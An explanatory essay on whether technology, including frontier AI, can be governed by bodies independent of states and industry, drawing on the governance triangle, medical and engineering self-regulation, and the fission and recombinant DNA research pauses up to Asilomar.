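# Can technology be governed by bodies that exclude both states and industry?

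## What it means to leave out states and industry

Governments and companies make most of the rules for powerful technologies. Governments pass laws and pay inspectors, and companies write policies for their own products and staff. Some people distrust both and would give the job to scientists, professional societies, campaign groups or panels of citizens. People have tried versions of this since the nineteenth century, in medicine, genetics, factory labour and the running of the internet. Julie Owono's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026) calls for a "third way" for artificial intelligence, independent of governments and corporations and answerable only to the public interest. Owono is a founding member of the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

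The complaint about companies mostly concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets written rules for how it trains and releases models as they grow more dangerous. In the 2023 to 2025 versions, the company promised not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. It dropped almost all of that promise in the February 2026 version, and its chief scientist said it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Owono also cites OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions and whose existence did not stop the company from adding mental-health features to ChatGPT, though former employees and others urged caution.

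On the government side, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators read the label as political retaliation. Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying among its reasons. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after a scandal over sexualised deepfakes of women and children. Owono concedes that governments may be tempted to ban a platform whose owner ignores court orders, but doubts that such blanket bans meet the international standard for limits on free expression, which requires legality, necessity and proportionality.

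These cases all show companies and governments failing, but that doesn't mean anyone else would do better. Owono's one example of an alternative is the Oversight Board, which now picks its own members but gets all its money from Meta. A notice for one of Owono's talks, Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring AI accountability*, also identifies only one outside body with the power to bind a technology company.

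Owono proposes a mix of oversight boards, watchdog groups, university laboratories and "user councils". Companies would set up the boards and accept their decisions as binding. Each board would choose its own members from open nominations, judge complaints and look ahead to new risks. An industry-wide fund would pay for the boards so that none depended on a single company. The findings would also go to shareholders and advertisers, and Owono cites a study of 52 US listed companies in which those with formal accountability structures for social risk had steadier share prices. This is weak support, because steady companies may be the ones that build such structures, and a slightly more volatile share price is a mild penalty for not having them. Still, the idea has drawn wider interest, and Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* lists four more articles on independent oversight or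 evaluation of AI from September and October 2026, one of them also by Owono.

### The governance triangle

In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international regulation, place rule-making schemes in a triangle with states at one corner, firms at another and non-governmental groups (charities, campaigners, unions) at the third. The larger the part one kind of actor plays in running a scheme, the closer the scheme is to that actor's corner. The triangle has seven zones, which they describe again in *International regulation without international government* (2010). One kind of actor dominates in each of the three corner zones, two kinds share control in each of the three zones between the corners, and all three have a real part in the central zone. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative is in the central zone because governments,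 oil and mining companies and campaign groups together oversee the publication of payments for natural resources.

A body that excludes both states and industry belongs in the non-governmental corner, one of seven zones. Scientists have no corner of their own, and their place depends on whom they govern. A panel of biologists that judges the safety of a drug company is an outside group. A society of biologists that disciplines other biologists is practising self-regulation, because the people who make and enforce the rules are also subject to them. In that respect it resembles a trade association, which sits in the firms' corner.

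Abbott and Snidal split the work of regulating into five tasks:

- agenda-setting, which gets a problem accepted as one that needs a rule
- negotiation, which produces the text of the rule
- implementation, when the targets of the rule change what they do
- monitoring, which finds out whether they really have
- enforcement, which makes it costly if they have not

Few schemes do all five. The Global Reporting Initiative mainly publishes standards for how companies report on their environmental and social record. It does not monitor, certify or punish companies.

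Carrying out every stage of regulation well takes four competences: independence from the targets of the rule, representativeness of the people it affects, expertise in the thing being regulated, and operational capacity, meaning the staff, money and reach to carry out decisions. Different tasks need different mixes of these. A group without engineers can put a danger on the agenda but will struggle to write a workable rule. A company can apply a rule to its own factories more easily than any outsider could, but few people would trust it to inspect itself.

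Abbott and Snidal argue that no single kind of actor has all four competences. Firms have expertise and capacity but lack independence. Campaign groups are independent of firms and can speak for people who would otherwise go unheard, but they seldom have much capacity. States have authority and staff at home, but production now crosses their borders, and some states are weak or too close to industry. If Abbott and Snidal are right, a body made up only of scientists or campaigners will lack at least one competence, usually capacity, and will have to get it from others. Their claim generalises about types of organisation and draws on work on labour, human rights and environmental standards, so an unusual body in another field could be an exception.

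Abbott and Snidal's remedy conflicts with Owono's. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009), they want states and intergovernmental organisations to act as "orchestrators" of private schemes, supporting and steering them while leaving much of the rule-writing to others. The UN Environment Programme, for instance, helped to create the Global Reporting Initiative. They think there is far too little orchestration of this kind.

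### Why voluntary rules need enforcing

Private bodies cannot make binding law, so their rules are voluntary, as Abbott and Snidal note in the same article. This hardly matters for some rules. A plug manufacturer gains by making plugs that fit everyone else's sockets, so nobody has to punish one that doesn't. Abbott and Snidal are concerned instead with the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back than if nobody does, but each does better still by carrying on while the rest hold back. The remark about competitors blazing ahead is close to a textbook description of this dilemma.

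A company that cares only about money keeps a rule when the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than what it would gain from the breach. If a breach is worth $100 million and outsiders would catch it one time in four, the loss has to be more than $400 million. This is a rough guide, because real companies also obey out of habit or conviction, or because their staff insist. A body that wants to hold a company to a rule needs a way to find out what the company does and a way to make a breach expensive, and it may have one without the other.

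### Four places to look for a state or a company

An independent body is a governing body whose members, money and appointments come from neither states nor the companies it governs. Enforcement power is the ability to penalize someone who breaks a rule, or to stop them. A fully independent body may have no enforcement power, or may depend on someone else for it. So it helps to ask separately where a body's members, money, appointments and enforcement power come from.

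Exclusion is easiest to check in a body's membership, by looking at who sits on it and who chose them. A minister or an executive without a seat may still have chosen the members.

A body's financial independence from states and industry depends on who pays for it and whether they can stop paying. Charitable foundations are hard to classify because they are neither states nor companies, but their fortunes may come from the industry the body governs.

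A panel's dependence on industry for information is harder to see from outside than its membership or funding. Most of the facts about an unreleased AI model are inside the company that made it, so even a panel with independent members and its own endowment may know only what the company chose to show it. Experts can also supply information and leave the decisions to others. Tech Policy Press' *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* sets out a plan with two pillars, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body. In that plan, the panel assesses evidence and identifies where scientists agree, and governments then debate what to do.

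The last place is enforcement, meaning who penalizes a breach. A body often depends for this on the parties it has excluded from its seats. For example, a professional council may consist entirely of members of the profession and be funded by their fees, yet still need a court to stop an expelled member from practising.

Owono's plan does well at keeping states and industry from choosing board members, since each board would choose its own. The money would still come from industry, though from many companies at once. Owono models the fund on the universal service funds that expanded internet access and on auctions of broadcasting spectrum, which work because governments compel the payments or control the spectrum. The plan gives the boards a mandate and resources to anticipate risks, but no stated right to inspect a model. Enforcement depends on the companies' consent. Owono asks technology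 companies to take these steps, and a company that declined would have no board overseeing it. Investors and advertisers might then choose to put pressure on it.

### The shadow of the state

A state can also influence a private scheme without taking part in it. The shadow of the state, which political scientists often call the "shadow of hierarchy", is the threat of law that makes people accept private rules. For example, a government makes it known that it is considering a law. The industry would rather write a mild rule than receive a harsh one, so it agrees on its own code, and the government shelves its bill. The government neither sits on the body that runs the code nor funds it, but the code would not exist without the government's threat to legislate.

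In European environmental policy, the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves, Adrienne Héritier reports in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. Once they had headed off the legislation, the threat weakened, and they carried out their promises under little pressure from it. One of the two sectors in the study performed better than the other, which Héritier attributes to market incentives. A private rule may therefore still work when following it is profitable.

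Threats of legislation can also backfire. In another European case, private rule-making began to fail straight after the Commission, the EU's executive, credibly threatened harsh legislation, apparently because the threat made it harder for the participants to agree among themselves. But when a private scheme does work, and companies signed up while a bill was pending and lost interest after it failed, the threat of legislation was probably what made them comply.

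### The levers

A lever is the particular thing a body can withhold or impose. Eight of them matter most in the cases from the nineteenth century to now:

- A licence. A professional body strikes off a member, who can then no longer practise.
- A grant. A funder refuses to pay for an experiment, or takes the money back.
- Publication. A journal turns down work that broke the rules, and the researcher loses the credit for it.
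- A job. Skilled people refuse to work for a company, or leave it. (An employer can use the same lever on them.)
- An order or a label. Buyers go elsewhere, or a certifier withdraws the mark that buyers look for.
- A connection. The operators of a network refuse to carry someone's traffic.
- A good reputation. Critics publish a bad rating or an open letter, which hurts only as much as other people let it.
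- A contractual right. A company signs a decision over to outsiders, who can refuse for as long as the contract lasts.

Licences and contractual rights usually depend on courts for enforcement. Grants do not, but states are among the largest funders of science, so governments often control them. Researchers can refuse a job and operators can drop a connection without relying on law, but many of them have to do it to have an effect.

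### What a frontier AI company needs

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Training means running enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. The companies then sell access to their models, usually over the internet. They need staff, computing power, data and capital, so anyone who can cut off one of these may be able to influence them.

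Individuals directly control one thing AI companies need, which is their own labor. Few people know how to plan and run the largest training runs, and they can resign or turn down a project without asking permission. But one resignation does a company little harm because it can hire a replacement, and a rival may hire the person who left.

Computing power comes from specialised chips, which data centres house by the thousand. A small number of companies design and manufacture the chips, and frontier companies either buy them or rent time on them from cloud providers. Governments can restrict chip exports and grant or refuse planning permission for data centres. A group of scientists or campaigners controls none of this unless it can persuade a supplier or a government to act.

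The data include text, images and code from the public web, licensed archives, and examples that people write or grade for pay. Models now generate some of the data. Publishers and website owners can refuse a licence or block the programs that collect their pages, but they have to go to court if a company takes the material anyway.

Capital pays for everything else, and a company spends much of it before a new model earns anything. Investors, larger technology companies and customers provide this capital, and a campaign could press any of them to attach conditions to it. But an investor who wants the company to beat its competitors is an awkward ally for a body that wants it to slow down.

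These levers work on a company, but less well on an open-weight model it has already released. Anyone can download and run such a model's trained parameters, so the company can no longer withdraw it. Cutting off the company's chips or staff might prevent the next release, but it wouldn't affect the copies already on other people's machines.

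## Professions that police their own members, 1858–2026

A researcher who quits an AI company can go to a rival, but a doctor expelled by the profession can't simply move to another hospital, because every hospital recruits from the same register. Expulsion can end a career, and fear of it gives doctors a reason to follow their profession's code.

A professional code becomes binding in stages. The state first reserves certain work, or the things that make it profitable, for people who hold a licence, and lets the profession decide who qualifies. The profession then writes a code, hears complaints and revokes the licences of members who break it. If a former member keeps working without a licence, the state has to step in again.

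### The General Medical Council

The UK Parliament set up the General Medical Council in 1858. Until then, 19 separate bodies regulated British doctors, each with its own test of competence, according to the council's *Our history*. Estimates from the 1841 census suggest that a third of doctors in England had no qualification.

The *Medical Act 1858*, in the Irish Statute Book's text, allowed unregistered people to treat patients but barred them from suing for their fees, signing valid medical certificates, or holding posts in the army, prisons, workhouses or any hospital not funded entirely by voluntary contributions. Anyone who falsely claimed to be registered could be fined up to £20. The council could strike off a doctor convicted of a crime, or one it judged, after an inquiry, guilty of "infamous conduct in any professional respect". Parliament left those words undefined, so doctors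 decided what they covered, but it forbade the council to strike anyone off for adopting a particular theory of medicine.

All but six of the council's original 24 members came from the royal colleges and universities, and doctors' registration fees paid its running costs. The council was largely independent of government in its membership and funding, but its enforcement power came entirely from an Act of Parliament.

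Historians have often described Victorian medical ethics as a way for doctors to monopolize health care. Maehle's *Beyond Professional Self-Interest* calls this view one-sided and examines how the General Medical Council disciplined doctors between 1858 and 1914. The same rule may serve both patients and doctors, since striking off a dangerous doctor protects patients and reduces competition for other doctors.

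Doctors controlled Britain's General Medical Council for well over a century, and in the 1970s they tightened their control. After a government inquiry, Parliament passed a new Medical Act in 1978 under which doctors elected most of the council's members. Around 2000, hearings about serious failings at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, led critics to ask why the council did not strike off more doctors.

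The government set up an inquiry into the Shipman case under a judge, Dame Janet Smith. The inquiry's fifth report, published in December 2004, covered 23 years of the council's disciplinary work. The Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005) summarises it from the point of view of another regulator, which was worried about what might happen to its own procedures. Three of the findings explain how a profession can hold the power to punish and use it sparingly:

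- Administrative staff closed 65% of the complaints that the General Medical Council received in 2003. Some of these may have had nothing to do with a doctor's fitness to practise, but no panel had looked at them.
- In conduct cases the council insisted on the criminal standard of proof, which means proof beyond reasonable doubt. A panel that thought a charge probably true, but still had a reasonable doubt, had to clear the doctor.
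- The council chose the people who judged doctors, trained them, reviewed their decisions and could dismiss them.

Smith thought the council had worried too much about fairness to doctors and too little about patients. "The culture of unwillingness to report doctors is still there," Smith said (The Irish Times, *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*).

The inquiry recommended that elected doctors lose their overall majority on the council and that a separate body judge the cases. It also asked the council to consider the civil standard of proof, under which a panel need only find a charge more likely true than not. Smith had thought the criminal standard might still suit charges that amounted to a serious crime, but the UK Government decided that every regulator of a health profession should use the civil standard, applied flexibly according to the gravity of the case. The General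 Medical Council adopted the civil standard on 31 May 2008. The council explains in the *GMC response to Farriers Registration Council consultation on standard of proof* that its panels are not criminal courts and that most other professional tribunals already used the civil standard.

The General Medical Council's membership changed in two steps. vLex's text of the *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002* gives 19 elected, two appointed and 14 nominated members from July 2003, with doctors holding 21 of the 35 seats. From January 2009 there were 12 lay and 12 professional members, and the Privy Council, a body of government advisers, appointed them all. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2008* (2008) reports that 62% of the 35 responses to the consultation opposed this composition, many because they wanted a professional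 majority. Ministers answered that the public might see a council run by doctors as biased towards them. The council broadly accepted the order.

The licence remained as powerful after these reforms as before. The Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1* describes the General Medical Council as the only body that can strike off a UK doctor. In June 2012 a new tribunal service took over the Council's hearings. The Council now has six lay members and six from the professions it regulates. According to its own history, "Self-regulation was replaced with professional regulation."

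### Whether colleagues report each other

A medical licensing body can punish only the bad practice it learns about, and other doctors report much of that. They are well placed to recognise bad practice, but may hesitate to report a colleague they like, depend on for referrals or fear quarrelling with.

In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and others measured how often US doctors report impaired or incompetent colleagues. In 2009 they sent a questionnaire and $20 to 500 randomly chosen doctors in each of seven specialties, and 1,891 of the 2,938 who proved eligible responded. The questionnaire asked doctors whether, in the past three years, they had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague in their hospital, group or practice and, if so, whether they had reported the most recent case.

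In one survey, 17% of doctors (309) knew of a colleague who was impaired or incompetent to practise. Of these, 67% (204) had reported the colleague to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority. About a third had not, even though 64% of all the doctors surveyed completely agreed that doctors should report every such case.

Doctors who had stayed silent at least once chose from a list of reasons, and the most common was that someone else was dealing with the problem (19% of the 309), followed by the belief that nothing would come of a report (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). The workplace mattered more than most personal traits. In hospitals, 76% of doctors who knew of a case reported it, compared with 44% in practices of one or two people, where a report may mean losing a business partner. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported 45% of the time, compared with 73%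 for US graduates, possibly because they felt less safe accusing a colleague.

The true rate is probably lower than 67%. Doctors were describing their own conduct, and those who had failed to report may have been less willing to say so or to return the form. Reports to a hospital also counted, so some cases may never have reached the state board that controls the licence.

### Accountants who reviewed each other

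From the late 1970s, US accounting firms that audited listed companies had another firm inspect their work every three years. A Public Oversight Board, made up mainly of people from outside the profession, supervised these peer reviews, but the firms funded the board through their dues. In 2000 the board planned a special review of whether auditors were independent of their clients, and the profession's institute refused to pay for it.

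Enron, a large energy company audited by Arthur Andersen, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in its accounts. At about the same time, Deloitte & Touche, another of the biggest accounting firms, completed a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. Each reviewing firm knew that a rival would soon inspect its files in turn, and only a handful of firms were large enough to review one of Andersen's size. Reviewers also looked mainly at a firm's procedures, so a clean report did not mean that every audit was sound.

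In January 2002 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates financial markets, proposed a new oversight body without consulting the existing board, whose members then voted to dissolve it. That July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The new board inspects audit firms itself and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Commission appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. Levies on listed companies and brokers fund it, so the firms can no longer cut off its money. Auditors, like British doctors, lost control of their own discipline because of a scandal, and a body whose members the state appoints took over.

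### Safety is no defence for a restraint on competition

Competition law can also restrict a profession's rules, because a rule that binds every member is an agreement among competitors. The leading US case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to give clients price information that would let the clients compare engineers before choosing one. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw.

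The society defended the rule by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. An engineer who wins a job on price, it said, has a motive to cut corners on the design, and a wasteful structure is easier to specify than an efficient one. The government sued in 1972 under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.

The Supreme Court upheld an order against the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Neither it nor the trial court decided whether the engineers were right that such bidding was dangerous. US judges assess such agreements under the rule of reason, by whether they promote or suppress competition. The justices noted that the society's argument worked only if the ban kept prices up. They called a defence based on the dangers of competition "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman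 Act", so a profession that wants an exemption has to ask Congress for one.

The order also barred the society from adopting any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from that part (Vile, 2009, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*). Justice Harry Blackmun worried that the majority had left the professions too little "elbowroom".

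The ruling does not make every professional safety rule illegal, and the Court accepted that ethical norms can sometimes promote competition. An engineer acting alone may still decline to quote a price until the job is clear. Agreeing with competitors to refuse together is legally risky, even if none of them would refuse alone. If rival AI companies agreed to delay a dangerous product, a US court could treat the pact as a restraint on trade, and the product's danger alone would be a poor defence. Employees have more freedom to act together than companies or self-employed consultants, because US antitrust law exempts much of the collective action that workers take over their conditions of employment.

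### Doctors and executions

Lethal injection shows the difference between a profession refusing a job and punishing members who accept it. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980 but has little power to enforce this. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, notes that the AMA can at most expel a member, which does not affect the doctor's right to practise, and that only about 20% of US doctors belong to it. The medical boards that each state sets up to issue licences have the power to discipline doctors.

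In February 2006 California was preparing to execute Michael Morales with three drugs: a sedative, a paralysing agent and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. If the sedative failed, he would feel the other two while unable to move. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*, a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, told the state it could either address this risk in its protocol or have medical experts check that Morales was unconscious before anyone gave the second and third drugs.

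California hired two anaesthetists for an execution. Hours beforehand, they learned that they might have to assist directly and withdrew, calling the request "ethically unacceptable". Officials then looked for a doctor, nurse or other licensed person to inject a fatal dose of a barbiturate instead. They found no one and called the execution off, according to the Associated Press' *California delays execution* (2006).

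California has not scheduled an execution since, but the two anaesthetists' refusal is not the only reason. In December 2006 Fogel ruled that the state's protocol risked unconstitutional results, and in 2019 the governor imposed a formal moratorium. The refusal worked because a court had made doctors necessary. A refusal is also unlikely to have a lasting effect if someone else will do the job. Alper notes that prison officials in Missouri and Arizona had recently found new doctors to oversee executions, and that state laws conceal the identities of many who take part.

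North Carolina's medical board tried to use its power over medical licences to limit doctors' part in executions. In January 2007 it announced that doctors could attend an execution, as state law required, but that it might discipline any who helped carry it out. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*, the forbidden acts included monitoring vital signs and starting an intravenous line. The following month the state adopted a protocol that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's essential body functions.

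The medical board's threat to discipline doctors worked immediately. On 6 March the prison service told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March because no doctor would risk disciplinary action, and the court cancelled the date. The prison service also sued the board. A judge blocked the policy that September, and the state's supreme court upheld that decision by four votes to three in May 2009. The legislature had created both the death penalty law and the medical board, and the majority held that letting the board punish doctors for taking part would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly".

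The AMA's president objected that the court had taken over the profession's role as the judge of medical ethics. American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009) reported that the policy had been the only one of its kind in the country. The North Carolina General Assembly has since settled the matter in *Article 1*, under which helping with an execution is not the practice of medicine. The state has executed nobody since 2006, though the Clearinghouse attributes this to unrelated causes.

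Courts in Georgia and California had already rejected attempts to have doctors disciplined for taking part in lethal injections, and Alper found that, as of 2009, no US medical board had ever punished a doctor for it. Alper also doubts that boards should. A doctor who makes sure that a prisoner is unconscious may prevent terrible pain, and it was often the prisoners' own lawyers who demanded skilled supervision in court. The AMA takes the opposing view that doctors should never use their medical skill in an execution, even to reduce the prisoner's suffering.

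The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, certifies specialists and is separate from the state boards that license them. It ruled that it would revoke the certificates of anaesthetists who took part in executions. An anaesthetist without the certificate keeps the licence but may find it harder to get hospital work. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that 33 of the 34 death-penalty states at the time allowed or required doctors to participate. An article in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, argued that revoking certificates went too far, though it defended the right of private medical groups to censure or expel members who took part.

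The anaesthetists in California were withholding their own work, and no one had to accept the prison's offer. North Carolina's board was trying to use a power the state had lent it to stop other doctors from doing something the state wanted done. Licensing can hold doctors to a rule even when their patients complain or their employers object, but it is much weaker against the legislature that created it.

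### Computing has no licence

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, can expel members who violate its code of ethics, but expelled members can keep working as programmers because anyone can write software for a living. The code therefore has to work mostly by persuasion.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether showing people the code changes their decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical choice at work. Some participants first received the code and instructions to consider it, while a control group did not. The researchers found no effect on the choices. Made-up scenarios may miss slower influences, such as a code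 that shapes a university course or gives a worried employee something to cite to a manager. But the result gives little reason to think that showing engineers a code without penalties changes what they decide.

The United States tried to license software engineers. In 2013 the national council that sets professional engineering exams for the state licensing boards introduced one for software. Only 81 people took it before the council withdrew it in 2019. Few had a reason to, because almost no software job required the licence. Even in traditional engineering, only part of the work is reserved for licensed engineers. In the 1978 case the Supreme Court put the number of registered engineers at about 325,000, out of more than 750,000 people with engineering degrees.

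Licensing AI developers in the same way would require a legislature to decide which tasks only licensed people may do. That decision is easier for surgery than for AI, where hundreds of people may contribute to a single model and much of the work resembles ordinary programming. Licensing would also require a professional body with enough standing to judge misconduct. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or the work could move abroad.

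The best-known US proposals would license companies or their models instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the Senate that a new federal agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability. That September two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced models. Under either plan the state would confer the power to withdraw a licence, and AI researchers would have only as much say over it as the government gave them. But in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that it would be disastrous to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI.

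## Scientists who paused their own research, 1939–1984

Most scientists have no licence that a professional body could take away. Whoever controls their laboratories, money or journals can stop their research, but colleagues can only try to persuade them. Physicists tried persuasion in 1939, and it failed within about two months. Biologists tried it in 1974, and their voluntary pause held for seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that the US government then enforced.

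### Keeping fission out of the journals

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced much lighter elements. The uranium nucleus was splitting, a process physicists named fission. If each split released two or more new neutrons, those could split other nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, feared that Germany would build one. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was looking for the extra neutrons, and suggested that physicists keep such results out of the journals.

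Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons released by fission and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results in New York and asked their journal to hold their papers. A friend of Szilard's cabled Paris to ask the team again to withhold its results. Joliot-Curie refused in early April, partly because a related American finding had already reached the press. Later that month his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and within days two German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible explosive.

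Szilard and Fermi published too. Once Joliot-Curie had published the result, staying silent would have lost them the credit without keeping anything from Germany. Szilard also had no power to stop Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate with his own laboratory in another country, from publishing.

In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to help restrict the publication of fission research. A few journals published most American work on the subject, so he did not need the agreement of every laboratory. The editors sent papers on fission to a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, and held back any that Breit and his colleagues thought dangerous. The journals recorded when each paper arrived so that its author could claim priority later. A paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, about making a new bomb material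 from the common form of uranium, was held back until 1946.

This arrangement held because delaying publication did not deprive authors of credit, and because the war had changed their minds about secrecy. Germany occupied Paris in June 1940, and British physicists were already withholding their results. The voluntary phase was short. The US government had set up its own uranium committee in October 1939 and paid for more and more of the research. The army took charge in 1942, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made disclosure a crime. The missing papers were also a clue to the work being hidden. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from American journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

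### What gene splicing did, and what people feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different sources. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how they make it using plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria often carry separate from their chromosome. Researchers take a plasmid out of a bacterium and cut it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. They cut up DNA from another species in the same way and mix the two, and some plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The researchers then put these plasmids back into bacteria. When these bacteria divide, each daughter cell receives a copy of the foreign DNA.

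This gave biologists as much of a single gene as they wanted to study. If the bacterium could also use the gene, it might make the protein the gene encoded, such as human insulin. The foreign DNA was usually one gene or less, against thousands of the bacterium's own, but the worry was that a single gene might be enough to make a harmless microbe dangerous.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and it had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. In June 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and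 Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger, while Mertz told him she would not go on with her original project. After consulting other colleagues, Berg postponed the experiment that autumn.

Others were harder to persuade. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes and could reproduce on their own. He did not want to share them unless recipients acknowledged the hazard and took precautions. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later supplied such viruses only to researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding, and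 some of them broke it.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Splicing DNA became much easier in 1972, when researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. That afternoon two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. The next morning, in about half an hour, the participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem and to publish their request.

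The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, on Singer's suggestion. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July they published what became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new self-copying plasmids that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to form toxins, where they had neither before
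- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses

The committee asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" a third type of experiment, which joined animal DNA to plasmids or to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The moratorium on the other two types was to last until the hazards were better understood or there were ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

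Some of the signers had their own work at stake. Cohen had not been on the committee, and when he learned that it had met without any plasmid experts, he threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign, along with Boyer and two others from Stanford, which brought the number of signers to eleven. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, insisted that the document not look like a private letter, so the group became an official Academy committee before publishing it.

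Reactions to the letter varied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent out a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his ongoing work of the first type. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, complained in *Nature* that the letter was pompous. In France a government research agency imposed the moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer, so for some scientists the pause was not voluntary. In a 1975 interview quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague saying that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring a technique that they had asked everyone else to leave alone. The suspicion had some basis, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew of the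 plan.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for a US commission considering a ban on human cloning, reports no known breach of the voluntary moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach might have gone undetected. But the pause was easy to keep because it covered two narrow kinds of experiment that few laboratories could do, the leading competitors had signed it, and a conference to review it was only months away. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have put up with a permanent limit so patiently.

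### Asilomar, February 1975

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules met from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Nearly all of them were leading molecular biologists. He also admitted 16 journalists, on condition that they filed no stories until the conference was over.

Both the state and industry were involved in the conference. NIH was its main funder and employed several of the participants. One participant came from an army research institute, and others from Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle. Western European governments paid some of the travel costs. But all the participants attended as individuals, and the organisers treated the matter as one for scientists to settle. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who opened the meeting, told the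 audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Few participants had handled dangerous microbes. When a panel presented its proposals on plasmids, Anderson asked which members had worked with epidemic diseases, and the panel admitted that it had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Berg had invited individuals rather than organizations, so no environmental group, trade union or public health body was represented.

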